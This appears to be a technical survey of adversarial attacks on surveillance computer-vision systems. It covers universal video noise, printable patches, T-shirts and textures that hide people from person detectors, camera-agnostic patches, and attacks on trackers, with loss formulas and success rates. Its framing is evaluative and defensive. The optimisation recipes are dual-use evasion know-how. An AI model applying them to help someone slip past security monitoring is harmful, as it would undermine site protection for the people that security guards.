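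The main test used C3D with 500 videos from one dataset as the surrogate, and C3D and I3D on other datasets as the targets. The table shows how often each model misclassified UCF-101 videos.

| What was added to the video | C3D | I3D |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| U3D noise with random settings | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| The perturbation of Li and colleagues, computed on C3D | 80.2% | 54.4% |
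| U3D noise with optimised settings (stronger of two types) | 85.4% | 82.9% |

The older perturbation lost a third of its effect when used on a network it was not computed for, while U3D lost almost none. As with the flicker, though, an unoptimised version also had some effect. Against anomaly detection on surveillance footage, random noise succeeded just over half the time, compared with more than 90% for the optimised noise.

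Xie and colleagues also asked students to compare pairs of videos. The students reported a difference in 3.6% of the pairs with U3D noise and in 2% of the identical pairs. They spotted the older perturbation 85% of the time. An operator watching the monitor would therefore be unlikely to notice U3D.

The attacker still has to get the noise into the video. Someone who can do this has already broken into the camera network, and could presumably replace the picture with old footage. Xie and colleagues answer that the old footage would soon look wrong, because the attacker cannot predict which cars will arrive or what the weather will do. This is reasonable for a busy car park over many hours, but much weaker for an empty sterile zone at night, where a few minutes of recorded grass might be enough. Usual network protections, such as encryption and access control, would stop the attack before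 the altered video reached the classifier.

These success rates also count any wrong label as a success, including one sport mistaken for another, although a security product would raise no alert for either. The rates show that the models are fragile, but they can't be read directly as rates of missed alarms. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) continued this line of work by using image models to generate universal perturbations for video, so the surrogate need not be a video model.

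### From files to print

A printed attack needs no access to the network behind the camera, and the bound ε does not apply because a poster can be any colour. But the attacker controls only part of the scene and cannot set the pixels that the camera records. The print looks smaller from far away, narrower from the side and darker at dusk, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel values usually fails after any of these changes.

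The standard answer is a method called expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues introduced and tested on 3D-printed objects. Instead of optimising the print p for one view, the program optimises its average performance over a set T of random transformations:

minimise over p: E_t∼T [ ℓ(f(t(x, p))) ]

A transformation t places the print in the image x after rotating, resizing, brightening or blurring it, and ℓ measures how well the model f still performs. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the program can estimate it from N random draws at each step:

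g ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇_p ℓ(f(t_j(x, p)))

The print then becomes robust to the variations in T, but may not be robust to others. If T includes rotations of only up to 20 degrees, for example, the print may not work at 60. An average can also be misleading, because a print that always works at half the distances in T and fails at the others can score the same as one that works half the time at every distance.

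Detectors present attackers with another difficulty, as Wu, Lim and colleagues explained in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). A classifier gives one answer per image, but a detector scores hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes around each person, keeps the one with the highest score and discards the others that overlap it. If an attack suppresses only the best box, the next best takes its place, so hiding the person requires pushing every box below the threshold. This may be why some early stop-sign stickers worked against classifiers while common detectors still recognised the signs reliably.

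### A patch that hides a person

Stop signs all have the same shape and colour, whereas people differ in build, clothing and posture. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé presented what they believed was the first printable patch for hiding people from a detector. They targeted YOLOv2, a fast detector whose design and weights were public. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes for an image 416 pixels square. Each box has an objectness score (the probability that it contains any object) and a score for each class of object, such as "person".

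The program repeatedly pasted the current patch onto photographs of people, under random transformations, and adjusted it to lower the total loss:

L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

The detector term L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image:

L_obj = max(s_1, s_2, …, s_n)

Taking the maximum deals with the problem of substitute boxes, because whichever box is strongest becomes the next one to suppress.

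The printability term L_nps adds up, over all pixels p of the patch, the distance to the nearest colour c in a set C that a printer can reproduce:

L_nps = Σ_p min_c∈C |p − c|

Without this term, the optimisation might rely on screen colours that the printer would replace with something else.

The smoothness term L_tv, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_tv = Σ_i,j √((p_i,j − p_i+1,j)² + (p_i,j − p_i,j+1)²)

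The smoothness term favours broad areas of colour over fine speckle. A camera tends to blur speckle, so a patch that depended on it would probably lose its effect at a distance. The weights α and β, which Thys and colleagues set by trial, control how much attack strength is traded for a printable, smooth patch.

Thys and colleagues pasted the finished patches onto test photographs and measured recall at a threshold of 0.4. They treated YOLOv2's detections on the unaltered photographs as the truth, so recall without a patch was 100% by definition. A patch of random noise lowered recall to 87% just by covering part of each person, and the most effective optimised patch lowered it to 26%.

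Two variants were less effective. A patch that minimised the "person" score instead of objectness left recall at 78%, and one that minimised the product of the two left it at 39%. These patches tended to make the detector label the person as something else rather than remove the box. One came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. That could still defeat a rule that only responds to people, but it is unlikely to work on a detector with no teddy bear class.

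The 26% therefore describes digital images. Thys and colleagues also filmed a person holding a printed patch in front of a camera, and reported that it seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position. They gave no count of frames or attempts, and no comparison with a printed patch of noise. The footage showed that a printed patch could hide a person from YOLOv2, but not how often, from how far away, or for how long. The patches also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. Thys and colleagues expected a patch made with footage from a particular site to work better there. They did not test this, but it is a reason for a site to keep its footage private.

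### T-shirts and the cost of moving

Cardboard stays flat, but a T-shirt stretches and creases with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added this movement to the set of transformations. They modelled it with a thin plate spline, a formula for bending one image into another. For a point at (φ, ψ), the displacement in each direction is

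Δ = a_0 + a_1φ + a_2ψ + Σ c_i U(r_i), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift, stretch and tilt the cloth as a flat sheet. The sum adds the wrinkles, where r_i is the distance from the point to the i-th reference point on the fabric. Xu and colleagues fitted the coefficients to video of a person moving, then optimised the print over these deformations and the usual changes in size, angle and light.

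The tests used video of people walking, with a detection threshold of 0.7. An attack counted as successful in a frame if the detector missed the wearer but still found a person in ordinary clothes.

| Design on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, no wrinkles modelled | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
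| Xu and colleagues, wrinkles modelled | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Every design did worse when worn. Modelling wrinkles improved the results at least as much as moving from digital to real clothing reduced them, so ignoring the movement of cloth had been an important weakness. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, also attributes the poor results of earlier shirts to the wearer's movement and the softness of the body. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% for wearers standing still and 77% for moving ones.

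The shirt's success rate also depended on location and posture. It worked against YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors, where the light varied more. The rate was 32% when the wearer sat down and hid part of the print. A busy background made less difference, and the shirt worked in 65% of frames in a car park with vehicles and pedestrians.

The 0.7 threshold is high for a security system, and it helps the attacker. A person YOLOv2 detects with 0.5 confidence counts as hidden in this experiment but would trigger an alert at the 0.4 threshold that Thys and colleagues used.

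A per-frame success rate is also a poor guide to whether an intruder would escape detection. If the detector misses the wearer in 57% of frames and each frame is independent, the chance of missing him in ten frames in a row is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Real frames are not independent, however. A man walking straight towards the camera might go undetected for several seconds until he turns. The same 57% average could come from short runs of missed frames, which a tracker would bridge, or from one long run, which it might not.

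### Distance, angle and the wearer's back

Xu and colleagues found that their shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees from straight ahead. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could not see the pattern clearly. Outdoors, a person at CPNI's minimum size for an intruder on an operator's screen, 10% of the image height, would be about 42 pixels tall in a 416-pixel-high image. A print covering a quarter of his height would be about 10 pixels high, which leaves little room for a pattern. A higher-resolution camera gives both the attacker and the detector more pixels to work with.

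The shirt became much less effective when seen from 30 degrees, because a chest is curved and part of the print disappears around the side of the body. Foreshortening alone cannot explain the drop, since it makes a flat print only 13% narrower at that angle.

*Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) focuses on how the camera's angle limits a patch printed on clothing. A camera at the side sees only a fragment of the patch, and one behind the wearer sees none of it. Covering the garment with copies only partly solves the problem, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies, and the patch was not optimised to work in pieces.

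Hu and colleagues required every piece of the fabric to work as a patch. If τ is a randomly chosen piece, they minimised the average over all pieces of

U(τ) = (1/β)(U_obj + α U_TV)

where U_obj is the average confidence of the detector's boxes when people in the training images carry that piece, and U_TV is a smoothness penalty like the earlier one. To make the texture repeat, they treated its unit as the surface of a torus, or ring, on which a piece that runs off one edge continues from the opposite edge. The optimisation then covers pieces that straddle a join, so the joins are no longer weak points.

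The researchers compared designs by average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A value of 1 means the detector finds everyone without false detections, so a lower value means a stronger attack. In the digital test, they pasted patches onto photographs. In the physical test, three people wearing clothes made from each design turned slowly in a circle, 2 metres from a camera.

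| Design, tested on YOLOv2 | Pasted onto photographs | Worn while turning |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 0.352 | 0.995 |
| The same patch, tiled | 0.827 | 0.996 |
| Shirt pattern of Xu and colleagues | 0.744 | 1.000 |
| The same pattern, tiled | 0.844 | 0.952 |
| Repeating texture of Hu and colleagues | 0.362 | 0.359 |

The original patch and the new texture were almost equally effective on photographs. On a person who turned around, the patch had almost no effect on average precision, while the texture remained fully effective. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that digital results can fail to predict physical ones.

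The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older designs. Hu and colleagues copied them from the published papers, and neither was designed to work when the wearer was seen from behind. Average precision also counts boxes with very low confidence, which an installer's threshold would remove. A second measure was the share of frames in which the detector missed the person, averaged over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. By that measure, both older designs had some effect when the wearer faced the camera, but less as the wearer turned.

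By the same measure, the new texture hid its wearer almost every time from directly in front or behind, but was weaker from the side, where less cloth is visible. Garments with more cloth worked much better, with a dress scoring 0.89, a T-shirt 0.77 and a skirt 0.29. Hu and colleagues also found that the effect fell with distance, so the results at 2 metres are close to a best case for the attacker, and few perimeter cameras will ever film an intruder from that close.

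### A different detector or camera

An intruder usually does not know which detector a site uses, so transfer matters as much for clothing as for video files. The evidence on transfer conflicts. Thys and colleagues found poor transfer from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN. When Xu and colleagues designed a shirt against one of these detectors and tested it digitally on the other, it succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time. A shirt optimised against both reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, in each case less than a shirt made for that detector alone.

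Wu and colleagues found much better transfer in their digital tests. Their loss penalised every candidate box whose score S_i was above −1, and not just the strongest:

L = E [ Σ_i max(S_i + 1, 0)² ]

A score below zero means no person is present, so the margin of 1 keeps lowering the scores of boxes that are only just below zero, and squaring gives the most weight to the highest-scoring boxes. A patch computed on YOLOv2 cut the average precision of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5, on a scale of 0 to 100, and that of the newer YOLOv3 from 81.6 to 18.1. A patch computed on another version of Faster R-CNN transferred less well, cutting YOLOv3 only to 57.6.

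Their controls show that much of this drop came from covering people up. A plain grey patch cut the score of that first version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 50.0, more than half the drop caused by the optimised patch. A piece of a Seurat painting, chosen because it looked similar to the best patch, lowered Faster R-CNN's score no more than grey did. The optimised pattern therefore had an effect of its own, but the raw drop exaggerates it.

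Several differences could explain the disagreement, including the loss, patch size and measure of success. Xu and colleagues counted missed people at a threshold of 0.7, while average precision covers all thresholds. Wu and colleagues also tested posters and clothing, and found major differences between digital and physical performance. Hu and colleagues wrote that their texture's transfer was "not very good", though some effect remained. A site can't rely on keeping its detector secret, although a shirt made for another detector may not work against it.

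Cameras are another source of variation, because each model adjusts colour, contrast and sharpness in its own way before the detector receives the picture. Xu and colleagues filmed all their videos with one type of phone. Wei and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024) that earlier attacks had overlooked the camera's processing, which made them unstable and hard to reproduce. They added a simulation of this processing to the optimisation, in effect treating the camera as another random transformation. They reported that the resulting patches hid people from detectors in images from two cameras and four phones. This removes one obstacle that had protected real sites, but distance and angle remain obstacles.

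Other researchers have since extended printed attacks to trackers and thermal cameras, and developed defences. The success rates from 2019 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest because newer designs have replaced the detectors tested. Even with those detectors, small changes in the set-up mattered. For example, Hu and colleagues shrank the input images by half before attacking YOLOv3. A team that wants to know whether its system is vulnerable would have to test its own detector and camera at the distances where intruders would appear, with a plain printed garment as a control.

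## Unfamiliar scenes and deliberately odd behaviour, 2017 to 2023

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes how eight US Marines beat a people detector in a day. They used neither a copy of a detector nor heavy computing, both of which are needed to make a patterned garment. The detector came from Squad X, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that was meant to warn soldiers in cities when somebody was approaching.

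### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide its training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day, Phil Root of DARPA made a game of trying to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight Marines won. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, where Root could hear them giggling the whole time, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The published accounts do not explain what the other three did, and they differ on small points such as the distance, which WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives as 300 yards.

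Root, quoted in PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023), says the system had learned to detect people walking, and these people were not walking. This explanation fits the somersaults best, because a somersaulting man is in full view but never has a walker's upright outline. A man under a box can't be seen, so better recognition of people would not help much. The motion detectors of the 1980s might have done better with the box, since a box crossing open ground is a large moving region. Software that responds only to people raises fewer alarms for shadows and foxes, but it may also raise none for a moving box with a person inside.

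All eight Marines went undetected, but two pairs moved together, so there were at most six independent attempts. Six misses in six attempts would put the detection rate for such tricks below 39%, with 95% confidence, compared with 31% for eight. All the attempts took place at one site, against one prototype. The accounts give no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally that day, so the effect of the tricks can't be measured. DARPA's data are not public. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The story shows that people with no knowledge of machine learning found several ways past a trained detector within a day, but not how often that would happen elsewhere.

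### How a background becomes evidence

Training rewards a network for giving the right label, whatever it uses to get there. Take an invented set of clips that show either climbing or walking. The background alone points to the right action 90% of the time, because the film crew shot most of the climbing at fences. The person is small and blurred, so the movement points to the right action only 70% of the time. Suppose the two cues are independent and the two actions equally common. If the background then suggests climbing and the movement suggests walking, the probability of climbing is

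(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

A network that has learned these clips perfectly will output "climbing", and it will be right on about four in five similar clips. At a site where every camera faces a fence, the background carries no information about the action, but the network still treats it as evidence of climbing and will report guards walking past. In a car park, the same network could mistake a man climbing a drainpipe for a pedestrian. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and call the reliance on surroundings scene bias.

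Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how much a dataset invites this. They took a network trained to recognise places, fitted a simple classifier to its output, and used it to guess the action. If M is the accuracy of those guesses and M_rand is the accuracy of random guessing, the scene bias is

B = log(M / M_rand)

On UCF-101, the YouTube collection used in many of the attacks on video files, the scene alone was enough to identify the action 59.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for random guessing. This gives a scene bias of log(59.7/1.0), or 4.09, where 0 would mean that the scene gives no clue to the action. Diving48, a collection of dives filmed in similar surroundings, has a bias of 1.26.

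A more direct test is to hide the people. Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019), in *Mimetics*, used grey boxes to cover everyone in Kinetics, the video collection used in the flickering-light tests. They then trained and tested a standard video network with and without the boxes.

| Training clips | Accuracy on original clips | Accuracy with people covered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 38.7% |
| People covered | 65.7% | 63.9% |

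The network in the bottom row was trained only on clips in which boxes covered the people, yet it named the action correctly in about two-thirds of ordinary clips. For some actions, covering the people in training improved accuracy. Accuracy on "driving tractor" rose from 68.1% to 76.6%, presumably because the tractor is a better clue than the driver. However, the boxes still showed roughly where people were and how they moved.

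Weinzaepfel and Rogez then did the reverse, keeping the action and removing its usual surroundings. They collected 713 clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions, all of which a human observer could recognise. The network trained on the original clips classified 8.6% of the mimes correctly. When a man mimed playing the piano on a table covered with a cloth, it labelled the action "massaging back". A network that used estimated body posture scored only 32.8% on ordinary Kinetics clips but 14.2% on the mimes, so it lost a much smaller share of its accuracy.

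Missing scenery explains only part of the fall to 8.6%. Mime artists exaggerate, and the network did half as well on them (4.9%) as on other people (9.8%). Many Kinetics labels, such as those for eating different foods, are also hard to tell apart without the object. When the posture network had only the 50 mimed actions to choose from, its score rose to 25.1%.

### Swapped backgrounds and newer models

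Another test pastes a person from one video onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) gave several kinds of model five possible answers for each clip: the person's action, the action that matches the background, and three others. Random guessing would choose each answer 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
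|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, a conventional video classifier | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP, which matches single images to text | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 45.7% | 48.4% |

Making InternVL3, a vision-language model, almost ten times larger helped it recognise the person's action but barely changed how often it based its answer on the background. Showing it more frames helped with both, probably because movement is visible only across frames. Rewording the question also helped. With another model, GPT-4o mini, the best of 20 automatically written prompts cut background errors by 9.85 percentage points.

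In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded actors with motion capture and used the recordings to animate 3D characters, which gave them complete control of the scene. Given four possible answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 52.3% of the mimes on a blank background, 68.6% on a matching one and 37.2% on a misleading one. People scored between 98% and 100% on all three. The models tested were small even for 2025, and current ones may do much better, but the order of Gemini's three scores is what scene bias would produce.

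Video models also rely on shortcuts other than scenery. *RO-Bench* (2025) used text instructions to edit videos into unusual versions of themselves. Accuracy fell by 24% on questions about actions and by 11.5% on questions about whether an object was present. Changing the objects reduced accuracy more than changing the background or visual style. For a security team, an actor carrying an unexpected object may therefore be as useful a test as an unfamiliar site.

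Removing the background reduces errors but often discards useful evidence, such as whether a person is standing on a railway track or on the platform. When Zhou and colleagues gave a classifier only the cut-out people, the share of swapped clips in which it followed the background fell from 23.4% to 2.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Giving the classifier both the full picture and the cut-out person improved ordinary accuracy by about two points, but reduced the background errors by less than four.

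Choi and colleagues changed the training instead. Their network learned to name actions while a second classifier tried to name the place from the same internal features. With L_action and L_scene as the losses of the two tasks, the feature network minimised

L = L_action − λ L_scene, with λ = 0.5

The minus sign rewards features from which the place is hard to recognise. They also showed the network clips with the people covered, and trained it to spread its probabilities f_k as evenly as possible across the actions by maximising the entropy −Σ f_k log f_k. The place classifier's accuracy fell from 29.7% to 2.9%. After further training on new datasets, action-recognition accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101 and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48. These gains were small, but they were larger where the scene was a weaker clue to the action, as the theory predicts.

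### Noise, blur, darkness and moving cameras

A site can also become unfamiliar through its weather or its equipment. Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, altered test videos in 18 ways, each at five levels of severity, and ran six networks on the results. Their main measure compares the accuracy on altered videos, A_p, with the accuracy on clean ones, A_c:

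γ = 1 − (A_c − A_p)/A_c

This equals A_p/A_c, the share of its accuracy that a network keeps. The table gives averages on Kinetics for three networks. R3D and SlowFast are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels. MViT is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of a clip directly.

| Change to the video | R3D | SlowFast | MViT |
|---|---|---|---|
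| Noise | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Blur | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Camera rotation and shaking | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Compression | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Frames shuffled, reversed, skipped or frozen | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Noise, which gets worse in poor light, reduced SlowFast's accuracy by almost half and MViT's by less than a tenth. Two products could therefore perform equally well in a daytime demonstration and very differently at night. A constant tilt, like that of a camera turned by a storm, reduced accuracy more than a rotation that varied from frame to frame, perhaps because some of the varying frames were nearly upright.

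The networks' tolerance of shuffled frames, shown in the bottom row, is a doubtful advantage because it suggests that they rely mostly on what the frames contain and very little on their order. On SSv2, a dataset where many actions become a different action when reversed, SlowFast kept only 48% of its accuracy after changes to frame order. Kinetics accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can distinguish a man climbing into a site from one climbing out.

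None of the 18 alterations simply darkened the picture, but Schiappa and colleagues also collected 4,708 real clips with unusual lighting, scenery, actors or obstructions. The two networks they tested on these clips were generally not robust. Training on altered videos helped the convolutional network more than the transformer.

Newer models are more accurate to begin with but still lose accuracy when video is degraded. In *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, He, Boo and Yoon (2026) added simulated weather, obstructions, lighting changes and camera motion to videos. Accuracy fell by up to 35% for open models and by 11% to 17% for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. Some networks that turn video into features for other models now hold up well. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 kept 87% of its accuracy on corrupted first-person video, while VideoPrism, another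 recent network, kept 66%.

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open-weight vision-language models on everyday and driving videos with twelve kinds of artificial damage, including underexposure and rain on the lens. Every model's score fell by 7.8 to 11.4 percentage points. The benchmark also included 572 driving videos recorded in real rain, snow or fog, or at night. The best model on these videos, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 87.8% of all questions correctly and 86.5% of those about night scenes. These videos had no clear-weather versions, so the scores can't show how much the conditions lowered accuracy.

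Some rankings reversed on real footage. Gemma 4 beat Cosmos-Reason2 by 3 to 7 points in each kind of simulated weather but trailed it by 5 to 7 points in each kind of real weather. The scenes and questions also differed, so weather may not fully explain the reversal. Training one model on simulated damage raised its accuracy on real footage from 76.7% to 81.1%. With a high learning rate, however, longer training improved the simulated score but lowered the real one from 77.8% to 75.0%. These are driving scenes, and fixed cameras have different problems, but a buyer who compares products on artificially darkened clips could still easily pick the wrong one.

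### Acted fights, falls and guns

Cameras rarely capture real attacks, and owners of the footage seldom release it, so developers also use film scenes, sport and footage of actors. Transport for London likewise used simulated incidents in its station trial. A model trained on acted footage learns what actors do, and testing it on more acted footage can hide this problem because recognising acting raises its score.

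*An Overview of Violence Detection Techniques* (2022) found that most of the common violence datasets came from sport or films and hardly resembled surveillance footage. One consists of fights in ice hockey matches. A network could do well on it by learning how players bunch together on white ice, which would not help it detect a fight outside a pub. *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras* (2020) addressed this problem with 300 clips, half of them fights, collected mostly from YouTube. *RWF-2000* (2019) had already gathered 2,000 five-second surveillance clips the same way, and recorded which original video each came from to keep clips of one incident out of both the training and test sets. Otherwise a model could classify a test clip correctly just by recognising the street. The fights are real, but people tend to upload dramatic ones, so a brief shove in a corridor is probably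 underrepresented.

Gun datasets depend more heavily on acting. *CCTV-Gun* (2023) combined images from two acted datasets (2,857 and 3,294) with 1,616 frames of real robberies and shootings. Only about a fifth of the images are therefore real, and those come from 74 videos, so many show the same gun in the same hand moments apart. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) criticised another dataset of camera footage for its unnatural poses. A gun is easier to detect when an actor holds it clearly in view than when a robber keeps it against his coat.

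The clearest measurements of how much performance drops from acted to real behaviour are for falls. *OmniFall* (2025) trained networks on one staged dataset, then tested them on new staged clips from the same source and on real falls. Scores are F1, which here weights precision and detection rate equally, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Staged training set | New staged falls | Real falls |
|---|---|---|
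| Le2i | 100 | 58.8 |
| Up-Fall | 72.9 | 16.9 |

A system could score perfectly on staged falls and still do poorly on real ones. Some of the drop must come from new rooms and cameras, and anomaly detectors also do worse when moved from one camera to another. Combining eight staged datasets improved the results substantially, which suggests that lack of variety was part of the problem. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018), an earlier review that covered wearable sensors as well as cameras, also reported poor performance when researchers retested systems on real data.

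Acted falls look different from real ones because the actor knows what is coming. *Unrepresentative video data* (2018) compared the speeds of acted collapses and real falls on YouTube. Only 7 acted falls resembled real ones. Another 41 showed hesitation, and their motion was closer to that of somebody who had not fallen. A detector that misses these hesitant falls may be less faulty than its score suggests. Tuning it to catch them could make it raise an alert whenever somebody sits down carefully.

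*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested Gemini vision-language models on low-resolution thermal video of staged falls. The laboratory performers had to get up within seconds, and a model correctly judged several of their falls to be deliberate, but the test counted those answers as misses. The home recordings contained only nine visible falls, so even detecting all nine would only support a claim that the detection rate is at least 72%.

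Detectors probably also perform worse on real fights and robberies than on acted ones, though the gap may differ from the one for falls. A good actor may be able to imitate a robbery more closely than a faint, because a robber's movements are voluntary.

### Simple tricks or computed attacks

The Marines' success is relevant to a dispute about which attacks testers should spend time on. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) observed that most work on adversarial inputs limited the attacker to changes too small to notice, but they could find no convincing real case in which an attacker had to accept that limit. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it over. They urged researchers to start with a realistic account of what an attacker wants and can do.

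Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) supported the claim in their title, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, partly with phishing pages that had given a commercial image-based detector trouble. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and there was no sign that they had run an optimisation against the model.

This conclusion is easier to support for phishing than for physical intrusion. A phisher can put up a thousand pages and keep the ones that escape detection, so trial and error takes little effort. An intruder may get only one attempt, so preparation is more valuable. Intruders whose patterned jackets worked would also be missing from the record, because they would set off no alert for anyone to investigate. Still, a patterned jacket requires a suitable model, a print that transfers to the site's detector, and a camera close enough to see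 the print, while a cardboard box requires none of these.

Computed attacks reveal the worst case only among the changes that the optimiser is allowed to make. Finding the worst case is the usual argument for these attacks, and it is also NIST's reason for studying attackers who know everything about a model. An optimiser tries changes that no tester would think of, and if one works, it proves that a weakness exists. A week of failed attempts by a team of actors proves much less. But an optimiser that can alter each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels will never produce a somersault, so a detector that withstands every such change may still miss a man who is somersaulting.

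The stronger part of the reply is that attackers can reuse a computed pattern. Once one expert has run the optimisation, anybody can wear the shirt. Suppose 100 people try to enter a group of sites, and simple tricks work 20% of the time while a computed garment works 80% of the time. If only one person has the garment, about 20 people get in with simple tricks and about one with the garment. If 30 people have bought it online, 14 get in with simple tricks and 24 with the garment. The dispute therefore depends largely on how widely working patterns spread, and neither the phishing pages nor the Marines provide evidence on that.

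## Tracking, several cameras and thermal sensing, 2020 to 2026

Success rates for printed garments mostly measure how often a detector misses the wearer in a single frame. A real site also has a tracker and may have a second camera or a thermal sensor covering the same area. These components correct many of the detector's errors, but researchers have found ways to attack them too.

### How a tracker bridges missed frames

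Most trackers use a method called tracking by detection, which keeps the linking of boxes into paths separate from the detector. For each path, a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, predicts where the next box should be:

prediction = last position + velocity × time between frames

When the detector supplies a matching box, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

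new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1. An engineer who expects a noisy detector chooses settings that make K smaller, so one badly placed box has less effect.

To match boxes with predictions, the tracker measures their overlap, usually as intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is shifted 10 pixels sideways, they share 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000, so their IoU is 0.6. The tracker then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total IoU. When two people walk close together, that set may swap their identities.

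Some trackers also compare appearance. A second network turns each person's image into a list of numbers, and the tracker favours matching images with similar lists. This helps when a guard in a yellow jacket crosses paths with a man in black, but much less when two people wear the same uniform.

Two further settings control when paths begin and end. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation that, at 30 frames a second, means starting a path after six detections in a row and dropping it after 60 frames without a match. The first setting screens out occasional false boxes, and the second keeps a path through gaps of up to two seconds.

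### Missing half the frames in two different ways

Suppose a tracker is already following a man who stays in view for another 20 seconds, or 600 frames, and the detector misses him in half of them. If the misses are independent, like coin tosses, the longest gap will typically be eight or nine frames. The chance of missing any particular 60 frames in a row is 0.5⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion, so the tracker keeps him on one path for the full 20 seconds.

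Now suppose the same 300 misses come in one run, from the fifth second to the fifteenth. The tracker drops the path after two seconds of misses, and gives the man a new path and identity when the detector finds him again. A rule that reports anybody who stays for 15 seconds would catch him in the first case, but neither path lasts long enough in the second. The detector's miss rate is 50% in both cases. A printed pattern is more likely to cause long runs of misses than scattered ones, because the wearer's angle and distance change slowly.

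Independent misses can still delay a path or prevent it from starting. With a 50% miss rate, the average wait for six detections in a row is 2⁷ − 2 = 126 frames, or 4.2 seconds, and a man who crosses the view in five seconds has about a 30% chance of never getting a path. Jia and colleagues note that real systems often use smaller values for the tracker's settings, and they tested one that drops a path after five missed frames in a row. With independent misses at 50%, that tracker would lose the man about every two seconds.

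### Attacks on the tracker

Jia and colleagues studied driving video, where a car has to track the vehicles around it. They argued that an attack on the detector alone would need to succeed in more than 98% of frames to remove an object from the tracker's output, because the tracker keeps an object's path if it is detected once every 60 frames. No published attack came close to that rate. The argument holds when misses are spread evenly over time, but as the example above shows, a 50% miss rate is enough if the misses are consecutive.

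They then attacked the tracker's motion prediction. Their patch suppressed the vehicle's true box and produced a false one slightly to the side, which made the tracker estimate a false velocity. When the attack stopped, the predicted position was so far from the real vehicle that the tracker no longer matched the two. On 20 clips, the attack needed two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the vehicle.

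These were digital tests, and Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that later work questioned whether one physical patch could both remove a box and create another. With the recommended settings, the false path lasts two seconds and the real object goes untracked for a fifth of a second. That could cause a car to crash. With a fixed security camera at a fence, it would restart a loitering timer, but the detector would still pick up the intruder.

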